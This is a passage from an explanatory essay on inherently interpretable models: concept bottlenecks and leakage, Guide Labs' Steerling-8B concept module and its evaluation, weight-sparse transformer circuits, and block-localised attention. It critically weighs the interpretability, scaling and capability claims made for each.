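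Few of these studies compare an interpretable model with a post-hoc explanation. The apartment experiments compared visible formulas with hidden ones, and Lage and colleagues compared rule sets with other rule sets. A more informative experiment would give some experienced loan officers a rule list and others an equally accurate black box with post-hoc explanations. Researchers would introduce the same errors into both models and count how many the officers find and correct over several months.

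## Language models trained to be interpretable

A loan model chooses between two outputs, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and pieces of words. Five rules and a default can produce at most six different tokens, so a short rule list can't generate text. Longer lists soon become unmanageable, because there are 10 billion possible pairs of preceding tokens, and the right next word often depends on many more than two. As Seet and colleagues point out, the order of words in a sentence also carries information, unlike the order of columns in a table.

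Attention weights can't explain why a language model wrote "refuse" instead of "approve", because at any position the model uses the same weights to compute the scores of all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

Some researchers therefore change how they train language models so that people can interpret part of the network. They have tried routing predictions through named concepts, removing most of the network's connections, and confining attention to small blocks of text.

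### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed the *concept bottleneck*, a network in which the first part scores named concepts and the second part predicts the outcome from those scores alone. For example, a bank's network might read a borrower's file, score "unstable income" and "financial distress" between 0 and 1, and predict default from a weighted sum of the two scores. A loan officer who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

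Training needs two kinds of label, one for the outcome and one for each concept. It minimises

prediction loss + λ × concept loss.

The prediction loss measures errors in predicting default, and the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the concept labels. The designer chooses λ to set the balance between them.

The prediction loss also rewards the network for encoding other useful information in the concept scores, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose the log-odds of default are 4 × distress − 3. Two borrowers are both in distress, but the network gives a distress score of 0.9 to the one from a poor district and 0.7 to the other, so their predicted risks are 65% and 45%. The display shows the calculation accurately, but it attributes the difference to distress when it comes from the district, because the score named "distress" also encodes the district.

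Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the second part on the true concept labels instead of the first part's scores. Those labels contain no hidden information, so the second part can't learn to use any. But it also can't use information outside the list of concepts, and no list covers everything that matters in a text. Later designs for generating images and text therefore added a second channel for information the listed concepts don't cover.

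### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B is a language model with eight billion parameters from the start-up Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An ordinary transformer ends with a vector at each position, called the *hidden state*. The output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It scores a token by multiplying the matching entries of that token's vector and the hidden state, then adding up the products. Steerling-8B has a *concept module* between the transformer and the output layer.

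1. The module reads the hidden state and gives each of 33,732 named concepts an activation between 0 and 1. It does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the network learns for itself.
2. Each concept has its own vector. The module multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up. In the finished model, it uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones.
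3. It subtracts this total from the hidden state to get a *remainder*.
4. The output layer receives the named part, the unnamed part and the remainder added together. Because its scores are sums, each concept's contribution to each token's score can be calculated exactly.

The table gives an invented example in which the model chooses between two words.

| Source | Activation | Contribution to "default" | Contribution to "repay" |
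|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: late payments | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Named concept: steady income | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | – | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total score | – | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The model scores "default" 1.4 points higher than "repay", which makes it about four times as likely. Late payments add 1.8 points in favour of "default", and steady income takes away 1.0 point. Unlike attention weights, these numbers explain why the model scored "default" higher.

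Training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others. The first, the concept loss, compares concept activations with labels for whole passages of about 150 tokens. If a concept has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three positions, its estimated chance of appearing somewhere in the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 64%, and the loss compares that with the label. The second loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out. The third penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

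To limit leakage, the team at first fed the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones. They reduced this to half the time during the main training and stopped by the end of a shorter second stage. From then on, the model could adapt its concept scores to help predict words. None of the team's four interpretability measures tests directly for leakage.

### Masking as a baseline for missing words

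Steerling-8B also differs from most language models in how it is trained and how it generates text. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a special mask, and the network learns to restore them. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, each time choosing the position where its prediction has the highest confidence. It then moves on to the next block.

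Masking gives researchers a better way to measure the influence of an input word. Post-hoc methods often give the model unfamiliar input when they delete a word or replace it with zeros. Steerling-8B was trained with masks throughout and has learned to treat them as missing information. If masking "late" lowers the score of "default" from 3.9 to 1.5, the drop of 2.4 is a reasonable measure of the effect of "late".

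Madsen and colleagues use a related calculation called integrated gradients. It moves the word's vector in small steps from the mask's vector to its normal value and averages how strongly the score responds along the way. Steerling-8B was trained only on the two ends of this path, although they describe the whole path as states it was trained on. The blends in between are outside its training data, just as zeros are for other models. Masking the word would avoid this problem but would require an extra run for each word. Neither method detects interactions such as the one in "not bad" unless it also tests words together.

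A third kind of explanation retrieves training passages similar to the model's output. The team says that similarity doesn't show that a passage caused the output. The comparison also depends on two other networks, a separate model that encoded the training passages and a small translator network that converts Steerling-8B's vectors to match that model's.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

A concept bottleneck needs labelled examples, and nobody could label this much text by hand, so Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas to label it automatically.

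1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages. A language model, Mistral Small, described each passage with 10 to 15 short tags, such as "fishing techniques".
2. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning. Mistral Small rated how coherent the clusters were, and the team discarded about 17,000.
3. Mistral Small named the remaining clusters. Merging near-duplicates reduced them to about 33,600 concepts, to which the team added some 130 labels for things like tone and references to demographic groups.
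4. A smaller network learned to assign these labels and applied them to 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

This removes nearly all the manual work that held back expert systems, but the labels are imprecise. Mistral Small, which had written the original tags and named the concepts, also rated how relevant the tags and labels were to their passages on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the labels assigned by the smaller network averaged 2.94, where 3 means that the concept is "moderately present". The team counted scores of 2 or higher as a success, although 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did, so its scores don't seem to be inflated.

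The team also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed words that are unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name for the concept, and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and no clear concept in 17%.

In the second part, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the word lists without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written. Names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of related words as well as a person can.

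It is much weaker evidence that people can understand Steerling-8B, because the study covered about one concept in a thousand and tested the labels, not the trained model. The team separately used Mistral Small again to check whether the model's own concepts match their names. It compared each name with the tokens that the concept promotes most, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. No one tested whether people who see the concept display can predict the model's output, find its errors or judge when to rely on it.

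### What the exact sum leaves out

The sum of contributions is exact because the remainder is whatever the concepts fail to cover. If the total is 10 and two concepts contribute 3 and 5, the remainder is 2. If they contributed 1 and 4 instead, the remainder would be 5. The sum would be exact even if the concept vectors were random, so exactness doesn't show whether the concepts matter to the model.

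The remainder also keeps the module from being a true bottleneck. The named part, the unnamed part and the remainder add up to the original hidden state, so in normal use the output layer receives the same input as it would without the module. If a user switches off a concept and the program recalculates the remainder, the remainder absorbs the change and the output stays the same, so an edit only has an effect if the remainder stays fixed. During training, the team randomly removed part of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. They also tried a smaller model without a remainder, but it lost so much capability that they kept the remainder.

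Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's output scores after the second stage of training. This figure includes unnamed concepts, and they don't report a separate one for named concepts. It also doesn't account for contributions that cancel out. For example, if the named concepts add 4 points to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4, and the remainder adds 1, the final score of 1 equals the remainder. By this measure, the concepts would still account for 8 of 9 points, or 89%.

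More fundamentally, the sum covers only the last step. The display may show that "late payments" was active at 0.9, but a transformer with billions of parameters computed that activation, and nobody can follow how. If the borrower's file says "never late", the concept might be active just because the text is about late payments. A reader would see that the concept pushed the model towards "default", but not that the activation failed to account for the word "never". RETAIN, the network for predicting illness, has the same weakness.

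The team defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a score, and says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model. By that definition, the claim of interpretability is sound for the step from concepts to output, but it is considerably weaker than what people usually mean when they call a short rule list interpretable.

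### Changing the output through a concept

If the model uses a concept, strengthening that concept should change what the model writes. The team tested this by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states while the model generated text. Another language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The table gives averages over 72 random concepts.

| Model and method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined score (harmonic mean) |
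|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no change | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, concept strengthened | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After second stage, concept strengthened | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Strengthening a concept had a clear effect but made the text worse, and asking for the concept gave a better combined score. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, didn't become active in the module at any strength. The team concluded that the model had never encountered such changes in training. In the second stage, they trained it to respond to these changes and to favour words associated with the strengthened concept.

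The later improvement is useful for controlling the model. It shows that the model learned to respond to an added concept, but not that this concept explains the model's ordinary output. Seet and colleagues similarly note that people can reliably change a model's behaviour without understanding how the model produces it.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

Madsen and colleagues make a striking claim about scale: the concept module imposes a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow as models get larger. They compared four families of model. Two write one token at a time, with and without the module, and two fill in masked blocks, with and without it. For each family, they set four budgets of computation and trained models of several sizes at each budget. They then estimated the lowest loss achievable for each amount of computation, C, and fitted the curve

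lowest loss = a × C^α.

A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as computation increases.

| Family | α without the module | α with the module |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Masked blocks | −0.053 | −0.072 |

These results show no sign that the module hurts performance more as computation increases. A fixed change in α does mean that the performance gap varies with computation. Taken literally, the exponents mean that models with the module gain about 2% on the others in the first family, and about 4% in the second, each time computation increases tenfold, so they would eventually overtake ordinary models. The team doesn't claim this. It attributes the steeper improvement to the list of concepts, which is the same for every model, so that the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at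 a disadvantage and makes the later improvement look steeper.

The experiment also covers a narrower range of computation than the three orders of magnitude the team describes. The budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50, and models with and without the module overlap over only a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the experiment. The team didn't train an ordinary model of that size on the same data, so there is no comparison at the scale where the claim matters most.

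A forecast based on the small models put Steerling-8B's loss at 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a long extrapolation, though worse than predicted.

The team also reports that all four interpretability measures improved with computation. This was true in the small models, where concept labels became more accurate, the named and unnamed parts overlapped less, concepts accounted for more of the output, and their top tokens matched their names better. The trend was less smooth during Steerling-8B's own training. The match between names and tokens peaked in the first third of the main run. The overlap between named and unnamed parts rose sharply in the last third, fell in the second stage, and then nearly doubled, from 1.55 to 2.86, when the team trained the model to follow instructions.

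### How capable Steerling-8B is

The team says Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores, in per cent, before and after instruction training. The two columns are based on different sets of tests.

| Model | Before (seven tests) | After (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
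| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, the six other models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores about 11% lower in relative terms. After instruction training, the other five average 45.4, and the gap grows to 26%. The second comparison matters more to most users because they want a model that follows instructions.

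Neither gap measures how much interpretability lowers performance. The models differ in design, training data and computation, and developers reported most of the other models' scores themselves. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses are also unrelated to concepts. Late in the main training run, the team masked too much of the text, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell about a quarter below its best. The team also included too little mathematics and code. The second training stage repaired much of this damage. Comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary model trained in the same way would show how much of each gap comes from the concept module.

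All these results come from Guide Labs, and no independent group appears to have published a test of them. The company has released its models, so outsiders could check the most important claims. For example, they could measure how much the named concepts contribute on their own, or look for information about a person's sex or race in concepts that are supposed to describe something else.

### Weight-sparse transformers

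Steerling-8B makes only the end of the calculation readable. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to simplify the calculation itself. One obstacle is *superposition*, which Seet and colleagues describe as a network's tendency to represent more features than it has neurons. Each neuron then helps encode several unrelated concepts, so no one can give it a single meaning.

*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the connection weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one connection in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections has less opportunity to mix unrelated information.

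They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of text in a program with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as much of the network as it could while leaving the network able to do the task. The part that remained is called a *circuit*. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss.

1. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks of either kind. Another distinguishes double marks from single ones.
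2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely.

This shows why the head attends to the opening mark and what it copies from there, which attention weights alone don't show. The researchers checked that each circuit could do its task with the rest of the network disabled, and that the network failed at the task without the circuit. They also used a circuit to predict an error. One model works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text. A longer text dilutes that average, so the researchers could make the model miscount by adding items.

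This is much stronger evidence of understanding than a concept display, but it covers only simple tasks in small models. Making a network sparser also makes it less capable. A larger network can recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues struggled to exceed tens of millions of non-zero connections while keeping the circuits readable. They estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar capability. Steerling-8B's main training took about 161,000 hours of processor time, and with the same increase it would have taken 16 million to 161 million hours.

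Other attempts to simplify a network's connections have also been small in scale. Brain-Inspired Modular Training, for example, penalises connections between distant neurons. According to Seet and colleagues, it made networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks.

### Confining attention to blocks

A third approach leaves the network's connections in place and tries to make its attention weights easier to read. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) divides each text into blocks of two to ten tokens, with boundaries where neighbouring words differ most in meaning. Training then penalises attention between blocks, with a larger penalty for blocks that are farther apart.

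The penalty is stronger in later layers. The experiment uses GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and the strength in layer ℓ is (ℓ/11)^β. With β = 5, the strength is about 0.02 in layer 5 and 1 in layer 11. The early layers can therefore combine information freely, while the last ones should concentrate on a few blocks.

Diederich trained GPT-2 on one of his own books and measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. "Fidelity" in the table is his measure of how closely attention keeps to the blocks.

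| Penalty | Perplexity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 0.119 |
| β = 5 | 7.87 | 0.194 |
| β = 3 | 7.96 | 0.363 |
| β = 1 | 8.30 | 0.432 |
| Full strength in every layer | 9.27 | 0.509 |

The paper presents β = 5 as the best compromise because perplexity rises by only 4%. But at that setting, attention follows the blocks hardly more than it does without a penalty, so the rise may be small because the constraint has little effect. With β = 3, fidelity is nearly twice as high and perplexity only slightly worse, which seems a better choice if the aim is to read the weights.

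An example in the paper also shows why confined attention can still mislead. In the example sentence, a neural network finds something suspicious in a brain scan and sets off "an automated safety alert". In the last layer, the final full stop gives 58% of its attention to "The neural network" and 5% to "detected suspicious activity". Diederich concludes that the model bases the safety decision mainly on the subject of the sentence. However, the model is only predicting what follows the full stop, and language models often give the first few tokens a lot of attention regardless of their content. The earlier layers have also already mixed information between the blocks. The block boundaries aren't always meaningful either, as one separates "automated" from "safety alert". The study didn't test whether people understand the model better, or whether removing a heavily weighted block changes its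 predictions.

### The distance to leading models

GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters and dates from 2019. The weight-sparse models are weaker. Leo Gao told *MIT Technology Review* that they were at most about as capable as GPT-1, which dates from 2018. Steerling-8B is far more capable than both, but it was compared with models released between 2023 and early 2025. After instruction training, it solved 49% of a set of school mathematics problems on which leading models had already passed 95% in 2024.

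The difference in computation is just as large. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, about 500 times as many as Steerling-8B. The developers of today's leading models rarely publish such figures, but they have probably used far more. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept module to make up less than 1% of a frontier model, so its size is unlikely to be the obstacle. It is harder to know whether 33,732 topics, drawn mostly from the content of documents, would describe what a much more capable model is doing when it writes a proof or plans a long task.
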